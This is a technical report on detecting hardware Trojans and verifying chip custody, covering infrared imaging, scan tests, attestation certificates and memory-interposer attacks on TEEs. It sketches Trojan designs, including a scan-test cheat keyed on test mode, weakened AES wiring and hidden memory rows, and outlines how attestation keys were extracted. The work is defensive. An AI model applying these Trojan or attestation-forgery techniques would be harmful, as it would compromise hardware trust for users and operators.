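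Sampling soon becomes impractical against an attacker who can do that. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours of microscope time. At that rate, one microscope running day and night would need almost 15 months to image 299 chips and more than 12 years to image 2,995.

A targeted attack that alters only a few chips can also go undetected when every sampled chip passes. If 299 chips pass, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips are altered, but a delivery of 10,000 could still contain dozens of altered chips. If only ten are altered, the buyer has to destroy about a quarter of the delivery to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether it contains 1,000 chips or 100,000. If only one is altered, the buyer has to destroy 95% of the delivery for the same chance.

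Imperfect imaging further raises the number of chips needed. If the laboratory recognises an altered chip only half the time, because of dust for example, *f* in the formula becomes *f*/2, and the 299 chips become 598. But extra samples help only if the failures are random. If the Trojan consists of look-alike cells, the laboratory will miss it on every chip.

The choice of samples matters as much as the number. If the foundry picks them, it can send unaltered ones. The buyer should choose the samples after delivery and draw them from the whole shipment, since altered chips may all come from the same few wafers.

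Buyers could share the work by having one laboratory examine samples for all of them, but they would have to agree on who picks the chips and why anyone should believe the results. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a thread on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, begins to look for a protocol that would settle these questions. It starts with destructive inspection because that method seemed the most powerful and the hardest to build a protocol around.

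The destroyed chips can also help check the rest. ASM International recommends measuring each sample thoroughly before taking it apart. If the sample turns out to match its design, the laboratory can use those measurements as a trusted reference for checking other chips without destroying them.

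## Can buyers check a chip without destroying it?

Destroying a few sample chips to inspect them doesn't check the ones a buyer keeps. With an infrared camera that costs a few hundred euros, buyers can look inside a suitably packaged chip on its circuit board and count its memories and other large blocks. They can't see its wires or, on a modern process, its individual gates. Electrical tests cover some of what the camera can't show, but a malicious chip can be designed to fake the results, and nobody has proved how much extra circuitry that would require.

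### Looking through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light, but it turns transparent at infrared wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. The silicon sensor in an ordinary camera loses sensitivity over the same range but still responds a little. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) used this narrow overlap to photograph chips already soldered in place.

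Many chips sit face down on the board, with the back of the silicon on top. The user removes the camera's infrared-blocking filter and shines an infrared lamp at the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal layers closest to the transistors, and returns to the camera. At 1,000 nanometres the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the image is roughly 100 times dimmer than an ordinary photograph. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

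According to bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the blog version of the paper, LEDs of 1,050 to 1,070 nanometres work well for lighting the chip. At shorter wavelengths, glare from the chip's outer surface obscures the image, and beyond 1,100 nanometres the camera barely detects the light.

The blog also shows how to convert a $180 inspection camera in a few minutes. *IRIS*, Huang's slides for a December 2024 talk, puts a complete manual set-up at under €300 and an automated one at about €5,000. A commercial laser microscope that does a similar job costs six or seven figures.

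The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about one micrometre, but the method is fast. Huang reported on bunniestudios in 2024 that his automated machine needed seconds per square millimetre, compared with about 37 hours for the electron microscope images of the 28-nanometre test chip. Software takes another 10 to 15 minutes to stitch about 200 images together, with some manual correction. Huang expects a few people with automated machines to publish reference images, which everyone else can compare with pictures from cheaper cameras.

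The maker has to leave the back of the silicon bare, as in many phone chips and some processors, because plastic, paint or film blocks the view. A mirror polish helps, because ridges left by grinding scatter the light. The wafer should also be lightly doped. According to bunnie's slides, wafers like TSMC's are suitable, but the heavily doped ones that Intel and SMIC may use scatter too much light.

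### From whole blocks to single gates

| Feature | What an infrared image shows |
|---|---|
| Processor cores, memories and connection pads | Each one, so a buyer can count them |
| Size of a memory | An estimate, to within a few rows or columns |
| Gates at 130 nm | Probably enough detail to count them across the chip |
| Gates at 22 nm | An upper limit, to within a couple of dozen extra flip-flops |
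| Individual wires | Nothing useful |
| Doping | Nothing |

Huang estimated the 22-nanometre limit from a chip with a roughly ground back, so a polished one should allow a tighter limit. His figure does not come from a blind trial like the one Puschner and colleagues ran. In December 2024 he was still training software to count the gates automatically.

Huang's slides use hypothetical attacks to illustrate these limits. In one, an attacker replaces a network chip with one that records a few kilobytes of traffic and sends it out when it receives a coded message. The new chip needs a small processor core and 4 to 16 kilobytes of memory, both easy to spot by comparison with a reference image. Huang estimates that such an attack would cost less than $300,000 to set up.

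A change inside a processor can be much smaller. An attacker could add 10 to 100 logic cells that let a program bypass memory protection by using one register in an unusual way. Huang considers this "probably detectable", because the layout tools would normally rearrange the surrounding logic to fit the new cells. A careful attacker could force the tools to keep the old arrangement, though this might slow the circuit or change its power use.

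An attacker can also weaken a chip without adding any gates. AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds, and many chips use the same circuit for every round. The attacker could alter a few connections between layers of wire so that only two of the rounds affect the result. The chip would still take the usual time and could decrypt its own output, and its infrared image would look the same. Someone who knew the key could expose the fault by comparing the chip's output with that of another AES program, but a root of trust is supposed to keep its keys secret.

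### Searching Baochip-1x for hidden memory

Malicious code has to be stored in memory, so a careful boot process overwrites all the documented memory, or fills it with a pattern and checks the result. This doesn't help if the chip has memory that the published design leaves out.

bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (May 2026) works through this problem for the Baochip-1x, which Huang had packaged for infrared inspection. A few extra kilobytes would not make the chip larger, and their power use would disappear among ordinary differences between chips. The attacker could also lock the memory until a program writes a secret sequence of numbers to a register, so a program that searches every address will almost certainly find nothing.

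But besides storage cells, a memory block needs decoders to select a row, and amplifiers and drivers to read and write the data. These circuits make even the smallest separate block large enough to see with a basic home imaging set-up. The buyer can count the memory blocks in the image and compare the total with the source code, and on the Baochip-1x the numbers match.

An attacker could enlarge an existing block instead, so the buyer also has to check the size of each one. One block in the processor's data cache should hold 1,024 words of 32 bits. The check goes as follows:

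1. The image shows a central spine with four dark rectangles on each side. These eight rectangles contain the storage cells, which are too small to see.
2. Along the bottom edge are 16 column circuits on each side of the spine. Each handles one bit of a word, which confirms the 32-bit width.
3. Each column circuit serves four columns of cells. If a rectangle has 64 rows, it holds 64 × 4 × 16 = 4,096 bits.
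4. Eight rectangles hold 32,768 bits, which equals 1,024 × 32.

The image shows the number of rectangles and column circuits, but the 64 rows are inferred from the source code. An attacker who made the words wider would have to add visible column circuits, while extra rows are harder to detect.

One extra row across the block would add four words, or 16 bytes, enough to hold an AES-128 key. The original 1,024 words use every 10-bit address, so an ordinary memory of 1,028 words needs an eleventh address bit and a larger decoder. Huang expects that change to be visible. An attacker inside the foundry could design a special row with less supporting circuitry. Huang puts the chance of detecting it at about even, though he leans towards detection at 22 nanometres.

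He concludes that imaging limits an attacker to hiding at most a few dozen bytes of memory, down from several kilobytes. The attacker would also have to hide the logic that conceals and uses those bytes.

Not everyone could repeat the whole check at home. bunniestudios' *Name that Ware April 2026* (2026) says that the detailed pictures came from a Hamamatsu laser microscope at a company called Fail Sec Labs. A home-made IRIS can resolve many of the same details, but less clearly. A buyer with a cheap camera can therefore look for extra blocks with some confidence, but may need the laser microscope's images to count columns.

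### Why a chip can cheat on a scan test

Wires are too small for infrared imaging, but an electrical test can check what they connect. The tester loads a test pattern into the registers through the scan chain, lets the logic between them run for one clock cycle and reads back the results. With enough patterns, the tester can work out what each small group of gates computes.

Consider a circuit that should allow an operation only if the owner requests it and the chip is unlocked:

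`allow = owner AND unlocked`

Four patterns cover every combination of the two inputs. An attacker can still pass all four with this version:

`allow = (owner AND unlocked) OR (secret_code AND NOT test_mode)`

During a test, `test_mode` is 1, so the second bracket is always 0 and the chip gives the correct result for every pattern. Trying more patterns in test mode therefore doesn't help. In normal use, anyone with the secret code gets through.

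The attacker has to keep the honest logic and add circuits that switch between honest and malicious behaviour. That extra logic takes up space, and imaging can limit how much of it there is.

Scan tests should also catch some changes that no image shows. The altered AES wiring would give wrong results in a scan test unless the attacker added logic to hide it. The same should be true of the look-alike cells in the Ibex backdoor, because they compute a different function from the originals. But Dorschel and colleagues did not try electrical tests, and they expect their stealthiest Trojans to be hard to detect that way.

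### How much logic could still hide?

Let *U* be the largest amount of extra logic that an infrared image could miss, and *C* the smallest amount that could fake all the correct test results. If *C* is greater than *U*, a chip that uses extra logic to fake its results can't pass both the imaging and the tests.

At 130 nanometres, *U* is small because most gates are visible, and Huang thinks a simple scan test may be enough. At 22 nanometres, *U* is a couple of dozen flip-flops. The cheat in the example needs only a few gates, plus the logic that recognises the code, so it could easily go unseen. The tester therefore has to make cheating require more circuitry.

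Huang suggested mixing values from normal operation into the test's checksum. To fake the answer, a malicious chip would then have to keep track of those values, which takes about one flip-flop and a handful of gates per bit. He later proposed on bunniestudios splitting the scan chain into segments and sending each one data that can't be predicted from the others. Running the test at high speed would force an attacker to put the malicious logic close to the circuit it imitates, because signals from farther away would arrive too late. The buyer would then have a smaller area to search.

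In 2023 Huang estimated that a few bits of such state would expose a cheat at 28 nanometres. His 2024 limit for 22 nanometres is much looser, and a cheat using only a few flip-flops would fit well within it. He now expects that tests will have to force an attacker to add dozens of gates at 22 nanometres and hundreds on the most advanced processes.

Nobody has proved a value of *C* for any of these tests. A proof would have to cover every circuit an attacker could invent, not just the Trojans researchers know about. Huang hopes to find a formal method for calculating how much logic an attacker could hide from a given test, so that designers can make scan chains strict enough. Until then, the combined method gives probabilistic evidence, which is weaker against a cleverer attacker.

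Attackers could also build a Trojan from gates that are already on the chip. Engineers often scatter spare gates through a design so that they can fix late bugs by changing only the wires, and someone at the foundry could connect these without adding any cells. When a reader raised this problem, Huang recommended including the spare gates in the scan chain, so that the test results change if anyone uses them. Designers have to do this before tape-out.

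Buyers also need the maker's cooperation to run the test. Makers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before shipping, because an attacker could use it to read everything in the registers. Huang suggests that makers leave the scan chain enabled and let the buyer disable it permanently after the inspection. That is easier for a blank chip than for a root of trust that leaves the factory with an identity secret already in its fuses.

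Even incomplete checks could discourage attackers, because one curious user with a microscope could expose an organisation that might have spent tens of millions of dollars on the ability to plant Trojans. The risk of exposure is a stronger deterrent when an attack affects many chips at once. If an attacker alters only one person's device, that person's own inspection is the only one that can reveal it.

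### X-rays, magnetic fields and power use

Other methods can show finer detail or detect activity that a photograph can't, but each one gives up something else:

| Method | Finest detail | Time | What the buyer compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared imaging | About 1 µm | Seconds per square millimetre | Design files or a reference image |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 40 hours for a sample under 5 µm wide | The chip's layout |
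| Laboratory X-ray tomography | 75–80 nm | About 10 hours for 1,200 cubic µm | The chip's layout |
| Magnetic imaging | 5–10 µm | 1–5 minutes per image | Other chips, then a layout |
| Power measurements | No image | Intended to be quick enough for every chip | Several known-good chips |

In X-ray ptychography, a machine moves the sample through a beam in tiny steps, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the overlapping diffraction patterns. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes an image with a resolution of 4 nanometres, sharp enough to show the transistors in a modern chip. But the researchers had to cut the sample out of the chip with an ion beam, which destroyed the chip.

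Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, used a related method that works on flat pieces of chip without isolating a tiny sample. They imaged a 16-nanometre chip at resolutions down to 18.9 nanometres and compared the images with the layout files for the chip's masks. Scanning a circle 40 micrometres across at the finest resolution took about two days. At that rate, one square millimetre would take more than four years.

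Both experiments used the Swiss Light Source, a building-sized X-ray source called a synchrotron. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Even then, scanning a square millimetre of the 2019 chip would take weeks. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, acknowledges that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The buyer also has to get the chip to the synchrotron and back, and someone could tamper with it or swap it on the way.

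Laboratory machines don't need a synchrotron, but their X-ray sources are much weaker. Commercial ones typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, reached 75 to 80 nanometres on a 130-nanometre chip with a modified electron microscope and a better detector. Their scan was more than 20 times faster than the group's previous one, and they think a two-hour scan would have been enough. Even then, a square millimetre would take more than half a year. They also had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometres and coat its back with platinum, so a buyer could not use it afterwards.

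Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used magnetic imaging to examine a running chip. They placed a thin diamond on the chip. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents below over an area of about 4 by 4 millimetres. A Trojan's trigger circuit draws some current even before the Trojan activates, which may slightly change the map.

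The researchers tested this by loading clean and altered designs onto an FPGA with its packaging removed. They detected some Trojans whose triggers made up only 0.5% of the logic. But across all their test Trojans, the method classified only about 77% of the measurements correctly, and it missed more than a third of the measurements from altered designs. They made 80 measurements of each design, so a full check takes much longer than taking one image.

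Their method doesn't need a known-good chip at the start. Software sorts the chips into groups with similar magnetic maps, and a laboratory destroys one chip from each group to compare it with the layout. This could make sampling far more efficient if an attacker altered only part of a delivery. But if the software puts clean and altered chips in the same group, the buyer could accept the whole group because the one chip tested was clean.

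Power measurements are simpler to make. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes them as a quick check between ordinary functional tests and slow laboratory work. Every chip runs the same program while equipment records its power use. Software trained on the normal pattern of known-good chips flags anything unusual, and the buyer sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% to 5% of sound chips. The normal pattern could come from chips that a laboratory measured before dismantling them.

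The proposal's experiment used a small microcontroller with altered firmware, so it doesn't show whether the method can detect altered silicon. A Trojan may also go undetected if its effect is smaller than the measurement noise or if it does nothing during the test. One altered version of the firmware contained a hidden command that the test program never used, and the researchers did not expect power measurements to reveal it. The buyer also needs a separate model for each type of chip and test program, and may have to retrain it after a firmware update.

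### Why the newest chips are the hardest to inspect

On a chip made with a 130-nanometre process, even a simple gate is larger than the smallest detail an infrared camera can resolve. A 3-nanometre process fits about 50 simple gates into a square micrometre. At that density, a Trojan of several hundred gates could take up less area than one flip-flop on a 130-nanometre chip.

Some new processes also place power wiring on the back of the chip, where it reflects the infrared light before the light reaches the transistors. Huang confirmed on bunniestudios that IRIS can't inspect these chips, and he knew of no reliable alternative except X-ray ptychography. Stacked chips cause a similar problem, because the metal layers in one piece of silicon hide the next. Magnetic and power measurements are also harder on large processors, because a small Trojan adds very little to the total current.

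A maker could build a stand-alone OpenTitan chip on an older manufacturing process and package it for inspection, but Caliptra is built into another processor and has to share its manufacturing process and packaging.

Huang proposes keeping the most important keys, and the encryption that uses them, on a separate chip that people can inspect. He favours processes of 22 or 28 nanometres, which are fast enough to encrypt data at about 10 gigabits per second. The link between the chips would again be exposed to attackers with access to the circuit board. The main processor would still handle the data once the separate chip had decrypted it, so a Trojan there could copy the data without needing the keys.

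## How can a chip's identity and custody be checked after fabrication?

A buyer can recognise a chip by the secret key it received at the factory, and can trace where it has been through the records of the companies that handled it. Anyone with a network connection can check the key. The records are weaker evidence, because most are ordinary business documents that buyers never see. Neither the key nor the records help much against someone with physical access to the finished machine, as three attacks on server processors showed in 2025.

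### From wafer to rack

A security chip goes through several steps on its way to a cloud company's server. Their order varies, and some makers install the chip's secret after packaging.

| Step | Who could interfere, and how | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry or test staff set aside good chips as "failures" and sell them | Counts of good, scrapped and delivered chips |
| Creating the secret | Someone with access to the factory equipment copies it | Usually nothing, until two devices use the same identity |
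| Issuing the certificate | An insider obtains a certificate for a key that isn't in a genuine chip | The certificate authority's log, compared with the test counts |
| Packaging | The packaging company substitutes another chip or adds a second one | X-ray images, and a check that the chip still has the key recorded earlier |
| Board assembly | The assembler fits a counterfeit or an extra part | A parts list and photographs of the board |
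| Shipping | A thief or an intelligence agency opens the box and alters the machine | Seals, serial numbers and delivery records |
| Installation | A technician swaps the machine or attaches something to it | Access logs, cameras and a new attestation |

Records from different steps are most useful when someone compares them. Suppose a foundry makes 20 wafers of 1,000 chips each, and 1,500 chips fail the wafer test. At most 18,500 chips should get an identity. If the certificate authority has issued 18,700 certificates for the batch, at least 200 of them belong to something other than a chip that passed. An insider who controls both counts could make them agree, so a different company should keep each count.

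Counting doesn't reveal a copied secret, because the copy uses the original chip's certificate. In Caliptra's procedure, factory equipment burns the secret into the chip, so whoever controls that equipment might be able to keep a copy. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor inside its chips, instead generates its own identity key, and the factory collects only the public half. To get the private half, a thief would have to attack the chip itself.

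### What a factory certificate tells a verifier

In a factory certificate, the vendor vouches that a particular public key belongs to one of its chips. A valid attestation therefore shows that the sender has the matching private key or, as in Caliptra, a later key in the same certificate chain.

Even with a valid certificate, the verifier doesn't know where the chip is, who has handled it or whether another device has the same key. The certificate also doesn't show that the circuit is free of malicious changes. A chip with a Trojan from the foundry goes through the same production line as the others and gets a genuine certificate, because the certificate authority sees only its public key.

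Attestation software generally has to assume that the hardware's signed claims are true. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that can handle attestations from many types of processor. They assume that nobody can manipulate the hardware into signing false claims. The verifier relies on certificates that typically come from the hardware's manufacturer.

### Letting operators issue their own certificates

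Someone who steals a vendor's signing key can make certificates for fake devices, and every verifier that trusts the vendor will accept them. The Open Compute Project is writing a specification, Device Identity Provisioning, that reduces this dependence. It lets a data-centre operator check a device on arrival and then install a certificate of its own:

1. The operator asks the device which identity keys it has, and chooses one.
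2. The operator sends a random number and asks for a certificate request for that key.
3. The device wraps the request in an envelope and signs the envelope with a key that the vendor has already certified. The envelope includes the random number and a list of what the chosen key depends on, such as the first firmware stage.
4. The operator checks the envelope, signs a certificate for the key and stores it on the device.
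5. From then on, the operator's verifiers ask for this certificate instead of the vendor's.

The signed envelope is the main technical addition. Server components already identify themselves to each other through a protocol called SPDM, which has a command for requesting certificates. But only the new key signs that request, so the operator learns that someone has the key but not which device it is in. An attacker who can interfere with the connection might submit their own key and get a certificate for it.

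If someone steals the vendor's signing key after a device has enrolled, a verifier that accepts only the operator's certificates will still reject fakes made with that key. The operator still has to trust the vendor at enrolment, which the Open Compute Project calls "point-in-time" trust. If the key was stolen before then, the operator could certify a fake, so it makes sense to check the device against order records and inspect it before certifying it.

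A tenant renting the machine can also add a certificate. If the tenant certifies a key that depends on the first firmware stage, the certificate stops matching when the operator replaces that firmware and matches again if the operator restores the original. The tenant can therefore tell that the approved firmware is in place now, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether other firmware has run since it was issued. Permanently revoking a certificate requires a separate system, which the specification does not cover.

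The January 2026 draft had only placeholders for the details of installing certificates and for confidential computing. By August, CHIPS Alliance had described how early adopters could deploy the scheme using the custom messages that SPDM allows. The alliance expected SPDM 1.5 to include the feature as standard and Caliptra to adopt it. Until now, operators have needed a separate proprietary arrangement for each vendor.

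### Parts lists, custody records and seals

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product and who made them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a common format for such lists in 2023. A buyer can use these lists to quickly find every server that contains a recalled or banned chip. But the supplier is describing what should be in the machine, so someone has to compare the list with the machine that arrives.

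Part of that comparison can be automated. In an Open Compute Project design, a server determines which devices are present and collects measurements from each. Devices without a root of trust can't provide these measurements. A counterfeit voltage regulator or an extra chip soldered onto a wire would not report itself, so the operator still needs photographs of the board. Another Open Compute Project document warns cloud companies not to rely on "procurement agreements or attestation alone".

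In a 2022 practice guide, NIST demonstrated how a manufacturer can sign a list of a computer's components, which the buyer's software then compares with the delivered computer. NIST's newer traceability framework, first published as a draft in 2024, covers events such as manufacture, shipment and receipt. Each company keeps its own records and links them cryptographically to earlier ones. A buyer can then follow the records back and detect any that were later changed, but can't detect entries that were false when they were made.

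FIDO Device Onboard, a standard for setting up new devices automatically, includes a digital voucher that each owner signs over to the next. The voucher shows who was entitled to the device, but not what happened to it in transit. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) lists supply chains among the working group's current projects.

Tamper-evident seals can help detect tampering during transport. A seal is a label, wire or coating that should show damage if someone opens the product. The sender has to record the seal's number and appearance, and the recipient has to check the seal against a record that travelled separately. Otherwise, an attacker can open the product and apply a new seal without being noticed. Seals also can't reveal anything that happened before the sender applied them.

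Few of these measures are compulsory. The position in late 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Measure | Who requires it |
|---|---|
| Factory certificate | CHIPS Alliance, for chips that use Caliptra |
| Operator certificates | Nobody; the specification is for voluntary use |
| Hardware bill of materials | No general legal duty; CISA's format is guidance |
| NIST's traceability and device-integrity work | Nobody; both are guidance |
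| Tracing electronic parts to their maker | US defence procurement rules, mainly for parts from outside authorised channels |
| Tamper-evident seals or coatings | The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard, for cryptographic hardware certified at Level 2 or above |

Buyers can make guidance binding by writing it into contracts. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project released S.O.L.I.D. 1.0, which they can use in those contracts. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes it as a set of concrete security requirements for data-centre devices. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese makers. This will increase demand for parts lists, because suppliers will need to know whose chips they use. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials from the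 same month, but only for software.

### How Apple checks its servers

Apple combines several of these measures in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server goes through the following checks:

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and photographs them at high resolution.
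2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in that server's Secure Enclave.
5. A user's device refuses to send data to any server whose certificate it can't validate.

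Apple issues this certificate only after the checks at the destination, so unlike a factory certificate, it also reflects the server's condition after transit. The images should reveal an added or substituted component, but Apple doesn't say they show the circuits inside each chip, so a foundry Trojan would probably not appear in them.

Apple also commissioned an independent examination of the process from EY (2026), which concluded that Apple's controls were effective in the year to April 2026. Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates. A single issuing session can cover thousands of servers, so software runs most of the steps. The procedure also includes a check that the offline signing equipment has issued no certificates outside these sessions, which addresses the risk of an insider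 certifying extra keys.

The audit does not fully cover physical custody. Some of the servers are in buildings that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not test those companies' physical security. Instead, Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year.

Apple's design also limits the harm if an attacker gets a few altered servers past the checks. A phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group doesn't know whose request it is. In a hypothetical case where one server in 1,000 is compromised and each request goes to a random group of five, the attacker could decrypt about 0.5% of requests but couldn't choose whose. To read one person's requests reliably, the attacker would have to compromise many servers, which Apple is more likely to notice.

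### What outsiders can confirm

Researchers can examine the software that Apple publishes for these servers. Before a user's phone sends any data, it checks the server's attestation that it is running published software. Users can verify the software this way, provided that the hardware correctly reports what is running.

Trust in the hardware depends on Apple, the observer and the auditor. EY's report is online, but under its notice its use is restricted and outside readers may not rely on it. EY's opinion covers the process, not the images or results for individual servers. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) concludes that Apple's approach doesn't let third parties verify it independently. That seems right, although the observer and the audit should make it harder for a single Apple employee to certify an altered server.

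In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple can't oversee the manufacture of these chips as it does its own. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two substitutes. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can quietly add a machine or rewrite its entry. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat them all. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. EY's audit period ended before the expansion, so its opinion doesn't cover these protections.

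### Forged attestations for under $1,000

The Intel and NVIDIA parts of that system use confidential computing. The processor encrypts a customer's data in memory, so that even the cloud company's software can't read it, and attests to the customer that the protection is on. Intel offers this as SGX, for parts of a program, and TDX, for whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP.

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks in which they connected a device between the processor and its memory:

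| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer servers with DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to get a signing key | – | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. According to Intel (2025), the first two attacks applied only to its third-generation Xeon processors, while TEE.fail applies to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

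WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that genuine Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can run a customer's software on an unprotected machine and still send the customer a valid attestation. WireTap used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and obtain a secret reserved for protected machines. TEE.fail forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust rating. TEE.fail also ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation check.

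All of these forgeries used genuine certificates and keys from genuine processors. The attacks don't transfer directly to Caliptra, which keeps its signing keys inside the chip rather than sending them through the server's main memory. But Caliptra's threat model also excludes attackers who open the package, so its certificates depend on physical custody too.

### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a vulnerability record for the two DDR4 attacks, but said that an optional memory-integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After TEE.fail, it still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD announced no plans for a fix either (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and gave the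 same answer to a related report (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

The position is consistent with the vendors' published threat models, but customers who knew only that their memory was "encrypted" could easily have expected more protection. Intel (2026) is more explicit in an April technical paper, where it rates memory confidentiality as only partly protected against physical attackers, even with the integrity mode on. Neither mode stops an attacker from replaying old data.

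AMD sometimes fixes flaws it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and the company released firmware updates for it in December 2025. That flaw was in firmware, while the memory encryption is in the silicon of processors already in use.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only once it knows about the theft. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that issued fake attestations with a real key, and Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the effect. A verifier with an old copy of the list will still accept the fake attestations.

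### Tying an attestation to an owner

Intel advised customers to find out how well a machine's operator protects it physically. An ordinary attestation doesn't help, because it identifies the processor but not whoever has custody of it. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download Google's published firmware for its protected virtual machines and run it on a suitable machine in a basement. The TDX attestation would look the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate that identifies the machine as its own, but customers can't easily check the Microsoft software underneath.

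Intel has since designed a general solution, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe. When a cloud company installs a machine, the machine generates an identity number, and the company signs a statement that this number belongs to its inventory. The processor includes the number in every attestation, so a customer can match it with the company's statement. Resetting the machine gives it a new number, and the old statement no longer applies. That helps after a suspected theft, because attestations forged under the old identity won't match the new statement. The scheme is optional, and Intel had not yet released the tools for it when the Ritual engineer wrote the post.

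With such a statement, a customer knows whose guards and cameras protect the machine. Large cloud companies have substantial physical security. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, so an outsider carrying equipment is unlikely to reach a server. An employee with legitimate access is a more realistic threat, particularly if the attack takes only 15 minutes.

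Secure custody of a chip doesn't prevent every forged attestation. Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 attack, Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestations without physically tampering with the machine.

The endorsement also depends on the company's inventory being accurate. A dishonest operator could move an endorsed server to a private laboratory, where it would keep producing valid attestations until the endorsement expired or the company updated its records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach regard this as an open problem. To catch the move, someone would have to check that the server is still in its rack, or the customer would need technical evidence of its location.

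## Which open-source software practices carry over to hardware?

Several open-source software practices, including shared code, public tests and coordinated reporting of flaws, have carried over to chip projects with little change. Outside audits and public logs work well for a chip's firmware, but nobody can yet link an audit or a log entry to the physical chip. Practices that rely on cheap, frequent releases carry over worst, because someone has to pay a factory to make each new version before anyone can use it.

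### Borrowing blocks along with their tests

Software developers rarely write their own encryption code, because they can use a library that others have already tested. Hardware teams can now do something similar. lowRISC's *Security IP* offers OpenTitan's blocks for AES, hashing, random numbers and big-number arithmetic to other chip designers. Engineers verified all of these blocks except HMAC as part of Earl Grey, and Caliptra uses many of them.

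Projects that reuse open hardware blocks can also reuse their tests. For Caliptra 2.2, lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others extended the tests of individual blocks, including AES, KMAC, the random number generator and the processor core. CHIPS Alliance lists constrained-random testing among their methods, meaning that a program generates large numbers of random inputs that obey a few rules. For AES, the rules might allow any message, any key of a valid length and a reset at any moment. The team planned to present the result as a framework that other projects can reuse. Caliptra's developers also publish their test benches and coverage reports, according to Bryankel, so a chipmaker can rerun the tests.

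Companies also benefit because, as lowRISC notes, engineers can still use their expertise in an open design after changing employers. For example, an engineer can keep working on the same AES block at a new company.

But a block that is secure in one chip can be vulnerable in another. For example, designers can switch off the masking in lowRISC's KMAC block to make it faster. At 100 MHz, it computes one type of hash at 2.34 gigabits per second without masking and 0.95 with it. The results of side-channel tests on the masked version do not apply to a chip that uses the unmasked one. OpenTitan and Caliptra also connect their blocks through different internal buses, so a borrowed block needs new connecting logic that its original tests did not cover.

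### Many vendors, one bug

Companies that use the same code also share its flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. An internal AI research model helped find the flaw 18 years after it entered the code. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a mistake in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPMs, security modules that store keys and measurements. The mistake could let an ordinary program read data stored in a TPM, and AMD believes that its own firmware TPMs inherited it.

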